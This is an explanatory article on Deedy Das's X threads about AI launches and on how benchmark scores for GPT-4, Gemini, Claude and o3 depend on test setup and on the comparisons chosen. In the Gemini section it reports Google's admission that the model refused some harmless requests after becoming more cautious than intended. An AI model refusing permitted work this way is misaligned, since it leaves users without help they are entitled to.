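# Deedy Das's threads on AI model launches and benchmark results

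## Who Deedy Das is and how his launch threads work

Debarghya Das, who goes by Deedy, is a partner at the Californian venture capital firm Menlo Ventures. He was previously a search engineer at Google and an early employee of Glean, which makes search software for companies. Many people know him from X (formerly Twitter), where he summarizes new AI models on or near the day they come out. A company announcing a model may publish dozens of test results. Das picks a few, adds an opinion, and posts a summary that takes about a minute to read, so readers who look no further are relying on him to choose the right results.

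### From search to venture capital

Das said in a Stack Overflow podcast interview, *Deedy Das* (2024), that he graduated from Cornell University at the end of 2014 with two degrees in computer science. He then spent a year at Facebook and four on Google's search team, where he rose from intern to tech lead, according to Analytics India Magazine. Much of his work there involved identifying what a query refers to, such as working out that someone typing "Obama" wants Barack Obama and not his wife or a film of that name. He also built up Google's cricket results. He left in 2019 and told the magazine that Google had become slow, averse to risk and more interested in promotions than in customers. Readers might keep that criticism in mind when he posts about Google's models.

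Das joined Glean the same year, when it was still called Scio and had no product. Its software now searches all the documents, messages and tickets inside a company. He started as an engineer, then managed engineers, and eventually led Glean Assistant, the company's AI product.

His job at Glean bears directly on his later writing because it exposed him to the problem of scoring a system's answers long before he began investing in the companies that publish such scores. In Latent Space's *Anthropic, Glean & OpenRouter* (2025), an interview on a podcast for AI engineers, he explained why it is so hard to tell whether workplace search is any good. Google learns from an enormous number of clicks, but a company of 10,000 people makes too few searches for that. The searches are also often so specialized that Glean's engineers would look at a customer's query and not know which result should come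 first.

On March 14, 2024, Menlo Ventures announced in *Menlo Welcomes New AI Infrastructure Investor Deedy Das* (2024) that Das had joined as a principal, a rank below partner. By then Glean had grown from fewer than 10 employees to more than 300 and was valued at $2.2 billion. Menlo announced his promotion on September 15, 2025, in *Celebrating Deedy Das’ Promotion to Partner* (2025).

Das has also changed his handle on X from @debarghya_das to @deedydas, and older articles and screenshots show the old one. A June 2024 copy of his GitHub profile lists the old handle too, but it also lists him as working at Glean three months after he had moved to Menlo, so it isn't reliable evidence of when he changed handles.

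### The threads and their readers

A launch thread is a post or series of posts on X that summarizes a new model around the day of its announcement. Das usually opens his with a verdict, followed by a short list of scores that includes a comparison with a rival company's model or with people.

A comparison helps readers who have never seen a test understand a score of 72%, whether it is with the previous best of 66% or with how few humans would do better. Das knows that phrasing matters. He told Latent Space that, as someone who writes online a lot, he has seen a couple of small differences decide whether people care about a thing or ignore it. Not all of his posts on new models follow this pattern, and some report what happened when he tried the product himself. The following sections examine examples of both, including his posts on OpenAI's GPT-4 and o3 and on the image generator in Google's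 Gemini.

The size of his audience is known only roughly. Menlo Ventures put his following at more than 200,000 on X and 100,000 on LinkedIn in September 2025. INSEAD's *Deedy Das*, a biography from his time as a principal, lists more than 100 million views for his writing, and Slush's *Deedy Das*, a 2026 speaker page for a startup conference, lists more than 750 million for his posts on X. Neither biography explains how the views were counted, and a view on X means only that the post appeared on someone's screen, so the follower figures are safer to use.

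New models are only one of his subjects. When he first appeared on the Latent Space podcast, in April 2023, the hosts introduced him as a commentator who was "great at distilling insights". In that episode, *AI-powered Search for the Enterprise*, they wanted to discuss his viral posts about threats to Google's business, investing in AI startups and exam fraud at Indian universities. His biography on Menlo Ventures' site, *Deedy Das*, lists his subjects as tech, immigration, India and search, while Slush's 2026 page lists tech, AI, startups and immigration. Neither page shows how much he writes about each subject.

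### His investments

Menlo is a large investor in Anthropic, which makes the Claude models and competes with OpenAI and Google. Das described the investment in the November 2025 interview with Latent Space. Menlo joined Anthropic's third major funding round (the "series C"), then the fourth, and in every round since has invested more than it needed to keep its share of the company constant. When Menlo first invested, Anthropic had no revenue and was valued at about $4 billion. By the time of the interview, it was valued at $183 billion. Menlo's announcements about Das don't include the size of its stake or his share of any profit, though partners in venture firms normally have one.

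He also helps run the $100 million Anthology Fund, which Menlo set up with Anthropic and which has backed more than 40 startups. Some are strategically important to Anthropic and others use Claude heavily, but the fund does not require companies to use Claude. According to his INSEAD biography, Das works closely with Anthropic, but he told Latent Space that people would be surprised how little he knows, as an investor, about how the company operates.

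Then there are the deals he made himself. His biography at Menlo Ventures lists five:

| Company | What it makes | Menlo's entry |
|---|---|---|
| OpenHands AI | Software agents that write code | 2024, seed |
| Goodfire | Tools for studying the inside of AI models | 2024, seed |
| Delphi | Digital versions of a person's expertise | 2024, series A |
| OpenRouter | One gateway to hundreds of AI models | 2025, early-stage agreement |
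| Wispr Flow | Voice dictation | 2025, series A |

Das sits on Goodfire's board and is a board observer at OpenRouter. He still owns stock in Glean, and said in the same interview that he was very happy with it.

These holdings sometimes give Menlo conflicting interests. Das told Stack Overflow that firms like Menlo traditionally pick one company in a market and never fund its competitors, which gives Menlo a reason to want Anthropic in particular to win. But OpenRouter takes about 5% of what its customers spend, whichever company's model they use. An excellent new model from OpenAI or Google is therefore bad for Menlo's investment in Anthropic but good for its investment in OpenRouter.

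An investor also gains from excitement itself. This came up in the Latent Space conversation as reflexivity, in which belief in a company brings it money, the money scares off competitors, and the belief comes true. Someone with 200,000 followers is well placed to help create that initial belief.

His work on market share shows how an interest like this can affect the choice of measure even when every number is correct. Das co-wrote a Menlo report in 2025 that put Anthropic well ahead of OpenAI among business customers. As the podcast's hosts summed up Menlo's figures, OpenAI's share had fallen from 50% in 2023 to 25% in mid-2025, while Anthropic's had risen from 12% to 32%. Das immediately added, without being asked, that the figures came from a survey, measured spending rather than the amount of text processed, and covered only what businesses spend on calling models from their own software,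 the market that Anthropic "happens to focus on". One of the hosts noted that Claude cost more than its rivals, so measuring spending makes Anthropic's share look larger. Das's qualification was fair, but somebody who saw only the percentages would have missed it.

Das has been similarly candid on other occasions. He called ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, the most incredible consumer product in a very long time and suggested that OpenAI may already have won that market. He also expressed worry about Claude's price. When a host called Claude Code, Anthropic's coding tool, the best way to use Claude, he objected that plenty of people prefer other companies' tools. Asked about Prime Intellect, another company in the Anthology Fund, he said he could be the sort of investor who "shills" everything he owns, but then granted that the company had its fair share of risks.

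He was also measured before he had any of these stakes. In April 2023, when enthusiasm for ChatGPT was near its height, he told Latent Space that he used it for most coding questions and for obscure ones, but that Google was still better for current information, such as today's film showtimes. He also doubted that customers learned much from labels like "AI-powered" and "state-of-the-art", since a user who gets two great answers and one terrible one can't easily say whether the system is smart.

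Das's praise for Anthropic's rivals makes it hard to see him as a simple promoter of Anthropic. It is weaker evidence against a general bias toward AI, because most of his holdings do better when any model impresses people. His technical background helps him spot misleading scores, but it also makes readers less likely to check them.

Das is open about his investments in interviews. He described Anthropic to Stack Overflow as "a big company that we back", and his page on Menlo's site lists his deals beside his X handle. It is harder to tell whether he discloses his investments in individual posts, because most survive only as quotations in articles, which may omit a closing disclosure. The dates of the posts are more informative. He wrote his GPT-4 post in March 2023 and his Gemini image post in February 2024, before Menlo announced his hiring. His o3 post, from December 2024, came after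 the announcement and praised a model made by Anthropic's chief rival.

### What a benchmark score measures

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. A tester gives the model each task, marks the answers by the rule and calculates the share that are right. Das described this to Latent Space as "here's the outputs we saw, and therefore this is the benchmark score", contrasting it with research that looks inside a model to find out why it answers as it does. A score records how one model did on one occasion, under conditions the tester chose.

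Those conditions are the test setup, meaning the prompts, tools, number of tries and computing budget the model gets. An invented example shows how much they can affect a score. A coding benchmark has 200 tasks. Model A always solves 110 of them, never solves 40, and has a one-in-five chance of solving each of the other 50 on any try. With one try per task, it solves about 110 + 10 = 120 tasks, or 60%.

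If the same model gets five tries at each task, and a task counts as solved when any try works, its chance of solving each of the 50 uncertain tasks is 1 − 0.8⁵, or about 67%. That adds 34 solved tasks, compared with 10 from a single try, and brings the score to 144 out of 200, or 72%.

If a rival, Model B, scored 66% with one try, the claim "72% to 66%, A takes the lead" would have the right numbers but the wrong conclusion, because A scores only 60% when it also gets one try. Users wouldn't get the 72% in practice either, unless they could tell which of the five tries was the good one.

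Even the gap between 60 and 66 is uncertain. If the 200 tasks are treated as a random sample of coding work in general, each score has a margin of error. For a score of 60%, the standard formula gives 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / 200), or about 7 percentage points either way. One of the podcast's hosts complained that AI companies take turns leading a well-known coding benchmark by fractions of a point. On a test of this size, a lead that small would not show which model is better.

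The choice of comparison can affect how good a score looks as much as the setup can. Model A's maker could leave out Model B and compare the new model's 60% with the 40% its previous model scored, a relative improvement of 50%. It could also test volunteers who average 50% and report that the model beats humans. If it tested professional programmers who average 85% instead, it would have to report that humans beat the model.

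Two people testing "the same model" may not be testing the same thing. When a developer releases a model for anyone to download, several companies may offer it on their own machines, and Das pointed out that its quality, its speed and the length of text it can handle then vary by company. He considers OpenRouter's practice of showing customers these differences one of its strengths.

Most of the numbers in a launch thread are company-reported scores, meaning that the company that built the model measured and published them, because few outsiders have had time to run their own tests on the first day. A company-reported score can be accurate, but the company chose the benchmarks, the setup and the rivals in the table, and it had an incentive to make choices that favored its model. Das then picks perhaps four of thirty numbers, and by that stage the footnote that gave the number of tries can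 easily have been dropped.

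## Exam scores, coding scores and product trials: GPT-4, Gemini and Claude

When OpenAI launched GPT-4 in March 2023, Das called the launch "UNREAL" and listed some of its scores. Most of them match OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), but he made mistakes with one exam:

| Result | Das's post | OpenAI's report |
|---|---|---|
| MMLU, GPT-4 | 86.4 | 86.4% |
| MMLU, Flan-PaLM | 75.2 | 75.2% |
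| SAT, GPT-4 | 1410 | 1410 (710 + 700) |
| 340-point exam, GPT-4 | 331, "on the GMAT" | 332, on the GRE (163 + 169) |
| 340-point exam, GPT-3.5 | 331 | 301, on the GRE (147 + 154) |

Das named the wrong exam and gave GPT-4 one point too few, though neither error matters much. The GMAT is a business school admissions test that was scored from 200 to 800 in 2023, and OpenAI didn't report a GMAT result. The exam with a maximum of 340 is the GRE, a graduate school admissions test whose total is the sum of its math and verbal scores.

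His score for GPT-3.5, OpenAI's previous model, was a worse mistake. He gave both models 331, which hid GPT-4's 31-point gain on this exam and so can't count as hype. That gain is big because the lowest possible score on the two sections combined is 260. GPT-3.5 did better than about 25% of test takers in math and 63% in the verbal section, while GPT-4 did better than about 80% and 99%.

Das also chose a conservative comparison for MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions covering 57 school and professional subjects. He compared GPT-4 with Flan-PaLM, which Google had tuned in a way that helped with this kind of test, and GPT-4 led by 11 points. Its lead over the best general-purpose rival without such tuning, which scored 70.7%, was nearly 16 points.

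The scores quoted from his post are all strong, but OpenAI published many weak ones alongside them. GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy programming problems from the practice site Leetcode but only 3 of 45 hard ones. It got 2 out of 5 on both Advanced Placement English exams, the same as GPT-3.5. On HumanEval, a set of short Python tasks, it scored 67.0%, but other researchers had already reached 65.8% by adding their own software to GPT-3.5. Someone hoping to use GPT-4 for programming would have learned more from the coding results than from its SAT score.

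### What the exam scores showed

On the day of the launch, Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of large language models, objected to this kind of post in a reply to Jim Fan, an AI researcher at Nvidia, rather than to Das. Marcus said that exam scores do not show robust intelligence.

The objection has force because an exam tests only a sample of what a person can do. Someone who can answer fifty questions about contract law can usually do many related things that the exam never checks, such as noticing when a client has left out an important fact. Nobody had established that the same was true of a language model, which is trained on far more text than any student reads and may have been trained on similar questions. *Brain in a Vat* (2023), a paper on what language models still lack, argued that GPT-4's results might come from cramming, meaning that it had memorized through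 repetition instead of learning to reason.

OpenAI knew that some exam questions had leaked into GPT-4's training data, so it scored each exam a second time without those questions and reported the lower score. This was a reasonable precaution, but it can miss reworded questions. *ChatGPT Participates in a Computer Science Exam* (2023) pointed out that OpenAI didn't release its exam data, so outsiders couldn't check for leaked questions themselves.

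In that paper, GPT-4 took an exam from the researchers' own university course in algorithms. It scored 24 points out of 40, about the same as their average student and 3.5 points more than ChatGPT had scored with GPT-3.5. The graders knew which answers came from GPT-4, so the comparison isn't perfect. Still, it suggests that the improvement was real and that "top 10% on the bar exam", one of OpenAI's headline results, was a poor guide to how the model would do on other people's tests.

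The best evidence against Marcus's argument came from later models. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.6 solved an open problem that Donald Knuth, one of the founders of computer science, had been working on for several weeks. Nobody had found a solution before, so the model can't have memorized one. In a passage quoted by the programmer Simon Willison (2026), Knuth called the result a "dramatic advance in automatic deduction and creative problem solving" and said he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI.

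This doesn't make the SAT a better test of GPT-4. Marcus was right that the scores alone couldn't establish robust intelligence, and OpenAI described the model as less capable than people in many real-world situations. But people who took the 2023 scores as a sign of rapid progress turned out to be right, and anyone who dismissed them as memorization would have been poorly prepared for the progress that followed.

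### Trying the product: Gemini's images

Testers can avoid the weaknesses of exams by using the product and reporting what happens, as Das did with Google's Gemini in February 2024. He posted that it was "embarrassingly hard" to get the chatbot to acknowledge that white people exist. He had asked for pictures of people from particular countries, and his screenshots showed mostly non-white women, according to The Daily Dot's *Why Google’s new AI Gemini accused of refusing to acknowledge...* (2024).

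The Daily Dot reported that a former Google employee appeared to have set off the controversy the week before, and then quoted Das's post without making clear whether he was that person. Das had complained about a faulty product, but within days other people were using the fault as evidence of a plot. Right-wing accounts posted their own results for the Founding Fathers, Vikings and popes, and one of them called Gemini a front in a "war on white history". Andrew Torba, the founder of the social network Gab, used the controversy to promote a rival image generator.

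He had also cautioned, "Your mileage may vary!", explaining that these systems are probabilistic and that Google was probably running experiments all the time. An image generator can respond differently each time to the same request, and two users may be using different versions of it at the same time.

The Daily Dot's own trial showed how much Gemini's results could vary. Gemini produced a white man, an Asian woman, an Indigenous man and a Black woman when asked for an American. It drew several white men and one man of color when asked for the Founding Fathers. It refused to draw either "a white person" or "a Black person". Another user, however, said it had lectured him when he asked for happy white people but had complied when he asked for happy Black people.

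Google paused Gemini's ability to generate pictures of people on February 22, 2024. The next day Prabhakar Raghavan, the senior vice president responsible, apologized in a blog post. He wrote that Google had tuned Gemini to show a range of people but had failed to exclude requests for which a range was clearly wrong, such as those about a specific historical setting. He said the model had also become far more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests. Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, told staff that the results were unacceptable. Google began restoring the feature that August.

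So Das had found a real problem, and no benchmark score would have revealed it. But a handful of prompts is too few to measure how common a problem is. Suppose a user asks for ten pictures and none shows a white person. If Gemini drew white people half the time, the chance of that would be about one in a thousand, so something is probably wrong. But the result is compatible with a true rate anywhere from zero to about 26%. This calculation also assumes that the user reports every attempt. When thousands of people try a chatbot and only those with strange results post them, the posts show that strange results happen but very little about how often.

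Das's phrase was fair as a joke about a tool that kept ignoring the obvious meaning of a request, and Google's explanation largely supported it. Taken literally, the phrase was stronger than his evidence, since the Daily Dot had no trouble getting pictures that included white people.

### Trying the product: a valley made by Claude

In June 2026 Das also posted about a trial that made a model look good. He had asked Claude 5 Fable, made by Anthropic, a company his firm invests in, to "Make a playable alpine glacial valley at sunrise". The program had to generate all of the scenery from mathematical formulas, without ready-made 3D models. Claude took screenshots of its work and used them to improve it. Backlist's *@deedydas* (2026), a page on a site that rates and ranks posts, reproduces only the opening of the June post.

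Even the opening includes details that a percentage score would lack, and they let a reader decide whether such a valley is worth the price. The job took about 30 minutes and 500,000 tokens, the word fragments in which AI companies measure and bill text, and produced about 2,500 lines of code. It cost about $25, or $50 per million tokens. Each line of finished code used about 200 tokens, many times what a line normally takes to write, so most of the money must have gone on planning, checking and redoing the work.

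It is hard to tell how good Claude is from one successful valley, because one success doesn't show that it is reliable. In the excerpt, Das doesn't say how many other requests he tried or what a rival model produced from the same one, though he may have covered either later in the post. His Gemini trial had the same limits, but he was reporting a clear failure, which is enough to show that a product can fail.

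### How launch tables flatter a model

Few of Das's posts about Gemini and Claude benchmark scores are available outside X, so there is no good record of how often he included the companies' caveats. The lines quoted from his GPT-4 post don't include OpenAI's warning about exam questions in the training data. The companies' tables show how much a short summary can leave out, and one table includes a number from his GPT-4 post.

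Anthropic released Claude 3 Opus in March 2024 and reported that it scored 86.8% on MMLU, against 86.4% for GPT-4, the figure Das had quoted a year earlier. Anthropic compared Opus with the original GPT-4, which OpenAI had since replaced with better versions called GPT-4 Turbo. In that comparison, Opus led on HumanEval by 84.9% to 67%.

Anthropic did disclose the problem in a footnote. It said that engineers had reported higher scores for a newer GPT-4 Turbo, and it attributed those scores to optimized prompts. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Lawrence Chan looked at the code those Microsoft engineers had used, found no special prompting on these tests, and concluded that Turbo was simply a better model. Turbo beat Claude 3 Opus on more than half of the benchmarks where both had scores. A forum post, *Anthropic release Claude 3, claims greater than GPT-4*, said Turbo was ahead on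 every one, but it excluded MMLU, where OpenAI later reported 86.5% for Turbo, slightly below Claude.

Chan, an AI safety researcher, still thought Claude 3 was the slightly better model, based on his own use. So Anthropic's conclusion may well have been right, even though its table was weak evidence for it.

Two months later, OpenAI made its own model look better by a different method. It reported that GPT-4o scored 88.7% on MMLU when allowed to reason step by step, and compared that with the scores of rivals that had answered directly. Chan notes that GPT-4o scored 87.2% under the same conditions as the others. That cut its lead over Claude 3 Opus from 1.9 points to 0.4, and he doubts that a gap so small means much. GPT-4 had once led its rivals on MMLU by 11 points, but by January 2026 the best models were scoring above 90%. The Center for AI Safety, Scale AI and the HLE Contributors Consortium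 (2026) wrote in *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* that this limited what MMLU could measure.

Companies also choose which tests to show. One count of 139 model releases in 2025 found that they highlighted 231 benchmarks, of which about 146 (63.2%) appeared in only one company's releases. Customers can't use launch announcements to compare companies on a test that only one of them reports.

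The Algorithmic Bridge's *Google Gemini 3 Is the Best Model Ever* reported that Gemini 3 Pro came first on 19 of 20 benchmarks in Google's November 2025 table. The table compared it with GPT-5.1, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's own previous model. In a *Bluesky Thread* on the launch, Tim Kellogg (2025) noted that the table omitted GPT-5 Pro, the latest Grok model and every Chinese model, though he thought Google had left out few important tests.

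Tests by Artificial Analysis, an independent company, support both the table and his advice. Gemini 3 Pro had a substantial overall lead. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, it scored 37% to GPT-5.1's 26%, almost exactly as Google had reported. But GPT-5.1 did better at following detailed instructions (74% to 70%) and reasoning about long documents (75% to 71%), according to *Gemini 3 Pro Is a Vast Intelligence With No Spine*, a launch review by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz. Grok 4.1 and the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking, neither of which was in Google's table, beat Gemini 93% to 87% on a test of using tools in telecom customer service.

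The same review reports that Gemini 3 Pro set a record of +13 on a test of factual knowledge that subtracts wrong answers from right ones. It got 53% of the questions right, which means it got about 40% wrong and declined to answer only around 7%.

Google's *Gemini 3 Deep Think Model Evaluation* (2026) omits some Claude Opus 4.6 results and one GPT-5.2 result. According to its notes, Claude had returned empty answers and the connection to OpenAI kept timing out. Google ran Humanity's Last Exam itself for the new model but took the older Gemini's score from another company's leaderboard.

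### The rise and retirement of SWE-bench Verified

The most important coding score in 2025 launches was for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real problems from open-source software projects. A model has to change the project's code, and tests then check whether the change works. Human reviewers selected the 500 from a larger collection because, as Anthropic explains, some of the original problems were impossible to solve with the information provided.

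When Anthropic launched Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, it published a bar chart showing its new model at 80.9% and the nearest rival, OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, at 77.9%. Another *Bluesky Thread* by Kellogg (2025) describes the chart's vertical axis as running from 70 to 82. Starting at 70 made Claude's bar about 38% taller than its rival's, although its score was only 4% higher. The lead was 15 problems out of 500, slightly less than the margin of error on Claude's score alone.

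The software around the model matters about as much. To work on one of these problems, a model needs a program that lets it open files, run commands and see the results. Anthropic has written that improving this program can greatly raise a model's score. In a separate comparison that gave the models only a basic command line, Opus 4.5 scored 76.8%, according to Willison. It still came first, but the change of setup lowered its score by 4.1 points, more than its lead in Anthropic's chart.

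Willison also found that 231 of the 500 problems came from Django, a toolkit for building websites, and another 75 from SymPy, a mathematics library. All twelve projects use the programming language Python, so a three-point lead on this test may not be relevant to a company that writes banking software in Java.

In February 2026 OpenAI, which had paid for the selection of the 500 problems, said that the benchmark had lost its value. The research group Epoch AI recounts in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026) that some of the problems had appeared in models' training data, and that many of the tests OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. The faulty tests especially affect how to interpret scores around 80%, because some of the remaining "failures" may be correct answers. A model could also gain its last few points by reproducing a memorized solution that a faulty test expects. Coding models had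 improved greatly by then, but a small lead on SWE-bench Verified was no longer good evidence of which one was best.

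## Contest ratings and ARC-AGI: the o-series reasoning models

Competitors in programming contests race to solve short, self-contained problems, whereas SWE-bench Verified uses ordinary software repairs. Contest sites rank everyone who takes part, so a writer can make a model's result sound concrete by saying how many people would still beat it, as Das did with OpenAI's o3 in December 2024.

o3 is a reasoning model, meaning that OpenAI trained it to work through a long chain of intermediate steps before answering. OpenAI had announced its first such model, o1, three months earlier in OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024). It estimated o1's rating at 1673 on Codeforces, a site that hosts programming contests and rates competitors on a scale similar to the one in chess. That put o1 ahead of 89% of competitors. GPT-4o, which lacked this training, had a rating of 808 and beat only 11%.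 The early version that people could use that day, o1-preview, was at 1258, ahead of 62%.

OpenAI also tested o1 on the AIME, a hard math exam for American high school students. o1 solved an average of 11.1 of the 15 problems with one try at each. It solved 12.5 when OpenAI took the most common answer from 64 tries, and 13.9 when a scoring program chose from 1,000 tries. The claim at the top of the announcement, that o1 "places among the top 500 students in the US", relied on the 13.9 score. OpenAI was more careful about a science test on which o1 beat experts with PhDs, warning that the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects.

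### Das's post on o3

OpenAI announced o3 on December 20, 2024. Zvi Mowshowitz's *o3, Oh My* quotes a post in which Das wrote that o3 "is 2727 on Codeforces", "equivalent to the #175 best human competitive coder on the planet". Das called this "an absolutely superhuman result for AI and technology at large". For comparison, he gave 2469 as the median rating of gold medalists at the International Olympiad in Informatics (IOI), the top programming contest for high school students.

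The rating and the rank were about right. OpenAI later gave a rating of 2724 and said that o3 would be among the top 200 active competitors. In the quoted text, Das doesn't give a source for the 2469, but the comparison was a good choice, since few readers know what a rating of 2727 means and most can imagine a teenager who wins gold medals for programming.

Das left out the word "estimated" when he reported o3's CodeForces rating. Nat McAleese, an OpenAI researcher, had announced "an estimated CodeForces rating of over 2,700". Without that word, the post reads as though o3 had competed on the site, which it had not done.

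### How OpenAI estimated the rating

OpenAI's researchers explained their method two months later in *Competitive Programming with Large Reasoning Models* (2025). They gave o3 the problems from 12 past contests for strong competitors, all held after o3's training data ended. For each contest, they calculated the score o3 would have received and where it would have placed among the participants. They then estimated the single rating that best fit all 12 placings.

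o3 could make 10 submissions per problem, and a problem counted as solved if any of them passed. People can resubmit too, but during a contest they see results only from a preliminary set of tests. If their program passes those and later fails the full set, they lose the points. The researchers ran o3's submissions against the full set from the start, which gave it a small advantage. They thought it made little difference, because the preliminary tests are usually strict and o3 seldom needed many submissions.

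A bigger difference is that o3 wrote 1,162 programs for each problem, and a trained scoring function chose which ones to submit. OpenAI published the results for all 102 problems, which makes it possible to calculate how much this helped:

| Programs submitted for each problem | Problems solved, out of 102 |
|---|---|
| One, picked at random | about 46 |
| Ten, picked at random | about 62 |
| Up to ten, picked by the scoring function | 73 |

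On one problem, only 6 of the 1,162 programs worked, and the scoring function put one of those six first.

Discarding bad drafts isn't cheating, since human programmers do it too. But someone who asks o3 for one program should expect results closer to the first row than to the last. Das could have included a warning, because people already knew that the rating depended on repeated tries. Nathan Lambert wrote in *OpenAI's o3*, his launch article for Interconnects, that the 2727 came from a vote among an undisclosed number of attempts.

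OpenAI's treatment of time, however, probably lowered the rating. Codeforces gives more points for faster solutions, and a model can work on every problem at once. The researchers removed much of that advantage by giving o3 the median score of the people who solved the same problem after the same number of failed submissions. They expected o3's real speed, on a very large cluster of computers, would have earned it a higher rating.

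The method of choosing submissions can change a model's rating by hundreds of points. OpenAI had also built o1-ioi, a version of o1 with extra training for the Olympiad. With no change to the model, its rating rose from 1807 with no filter to 2092 when OpenAI discarded programs that failed the public tests, and to 2214 with the full selection method.

o1-ioi did enter a real contest, the 2024 IOI, where it followed the students' rules and scored 213 points out of 600, about average. OpenAI later gave o3 the same six problems, with the same limit of 50 submissions each, and it scored 395.64. The cutoff for a gold medal was about 360. This supports Das's comparison more directly than the ratings do, although o3 took the test after the event and was a newer version than the one he had written about.

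### Better than nearly everyone

A difference between two ratings can be converted into a probability. If A and B are the ratings of two competitors, the standard formula for the chance that the first finishes ahead of the second is:

1 / (1 + 10^((B − A) / 400))

(OpenAI's paper omits the "1 +", evidently by mistake, since two equal competitors would then each be certain to beat the other.)

For o3 against the median gold medalist, B − A is 2469 − 2727, or −258. Dividing by 400 gives −0.645, and 10 to that power is about 0.226, so o3's chance is 1 / 1.226, or about 82%. Against someone rated 3000, B − A is 273. Dividing by 400 gives 0.6825, and 10 to that power is about 4.81, so o3's chance falls to 1 / 5.81, or about 17%.

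During the announcement, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman joked that an employee with a rating above 3000 had a few more months to enjoy being better than the model, according to Mowshowitz.

Das was right that o3 was extremely good but wrong to call the result "absolutely superhuman". Chess programs are superhuman in the usual sense, because no living player can expect to beat them. A rank of 175 puts o3 behind 174 people among the active members of one website alone. OpenAI's researchers wrote that the very best human competitors "remain much stronger than o3" and solved more than 85% of the problems in the contests they entered; o3 solved 72%.

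Das used the word for o3's Codeforces result, but the rank in his own post contradicts it. The word is easier to defend as a description of o3's range. The model also scored 87.7% on GPQA Diamond, the science test on which o1 had beaten the PhDs, and few of the 174 programmers could have matched that score.

Like Das, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues, 2024) used "superhuman" loosely that month, to mean better than the doctors in its comparisons. It tested o1-preview on medical cases. On five cases about treatment decisions, o1-preview got a median of 86% of the points, and doctors with ordinary reference materials got 34%. On six diagnostic cases, o1-preview got 97% and the doctors got 74%, but with so few cases the difference fell just short of statistical significance.

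o1-preview's list of possible diagnoses included the right one in 78.3% of 143 difficult cases from a medical journal, the result that attracted the most attention. The researchers compared this with earlier software rather than with doctors. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told people not to "get rid of your doctor in favor of o1", according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's o1-preview outperforms doctors in diagnosing tricky medical cases, study finds*. A later article by Narang, *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?*, also warns that the results don't show that AI is ready to practice medicine.

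### The ARC-AGI result

The o3 result that caused the most argument was on ARC-AGI, a series of puzzle benchmarks. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of colored grids, and the model has to find the rule that turns the first grid of each pair into the second, then apply it to a new grid. The puzzles are meant to be easy for people and hard to prepare for. On the first version, ARC-AGI-1, GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020 and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

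No posts by Das about this result, or about o3's score in mathematics, appear to be available outside X. There is no known dispute naming him over the o3 post. The criticisms below were aimed at OpenAI or at the general excitement, but they are relevant because they concern the same launch and model.

*OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), by ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, reports o3's results on 100 unpublished puzzles. The model scored 75.7% with 6 attempts per puzzle and 87.5% with 1,024, which took about 172 times as much computing. Using prices that OpenAI set later, ARC Prize estimates that the first run cost $26 per puzzle and the second $4,560. ARC Prize had paid people about $5 per puzzle.

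François Chollet, who created the benchmark, called o3 a "genuine breakthrough" in adapting to new tasks but didn't think it was artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can learn and do whatever people can. o3 still failed some very easy puzzles. He expected it to score below 30% on the next version, ARC-AGI-2, even with a lot of computing power, while a smart person would score above 95%.

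Some critics thought the score was less impressive because OpenAI had trained o3 on 75% of the public practice puzzles. Gary Marcus, who had also objected to GPT-4's exam scores, said this raised serious questions about the announcement. An OpenAI researcher replied that the puzzles were a tiny fraction of the training data and that the team had not been thinking about ARC-AGI. Mowshowitz sided with OpenAI, pointing out that earlier record holders had trained on far more puzzles. Training on practice puzzles does seem fair, but ARC Prize had not tested a version of o3 without that training, so outsiders couldn't tell how much it had helped.

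A high score on ARC-AGI-1 also didn't require a model with o3's general abilities, since a combination of many cheap programs from a public competition could already score 81%. Mike Bober-Irizar, another commentator, argued that earlier models had struggled more with the size of the grids than with the reasoning. When he enlarged the puzzles without changing their solutions, the number that o1-mini, a smaller OpenAI model, could solve fell by 80%. Part of o3's sudden improvement may therefore have come from handling large grids reliably.

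### The o3 that people could use

OpenAI released a model called o3 in April 2025, but it wasn't the one it had shown in December. OpenAI confirmed to ARC Prize that the public version was a different model, tuned for chat and products, and that it would not have as much computing available for each answer. OpenAI also said it had not trained the new version directly on ARC-AGI. ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025) gives its scores:

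| Version of o3 | Setting | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 preview | 6 attempts per puzzle | 75.7% | – |
| December 2024 preview | 1,024 attempts per puzzle | 87.5% | – |
| April 2025 release | Low reasoning | 41% | 1.9% |
| April 2025 release | Medium reasoning | 53% | 2.9% |

At the high setting, the released model returned answers to only 37 of the 100 ARC-AGI-1 puzzles, and ARC Prize left the result off its leaderboard. The answers it returned first were more often right, so a score based only on them would have been too high.

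The 87.5% score from December was genuine, but a reader who subscribed in April expecting that performance would have been disappointed, because OpenAI released a different version of o3. The released version scored 3% on ARC-AGI-2, and that score doesn't apply to the model in Das's post. When Das wrote his post, only OpenAI and its testers could use o3, so his readers couldn't check his enthusiasm against their own experience.

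### How the claims aged

The forum post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* soon cited the 3%, along with slow progress on other problems that people find easy, as evidence that AGI was not close. Scores on the benchmark then rose very quickly. By November 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra had scored 95.8%, according to ARC Prize figures that Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

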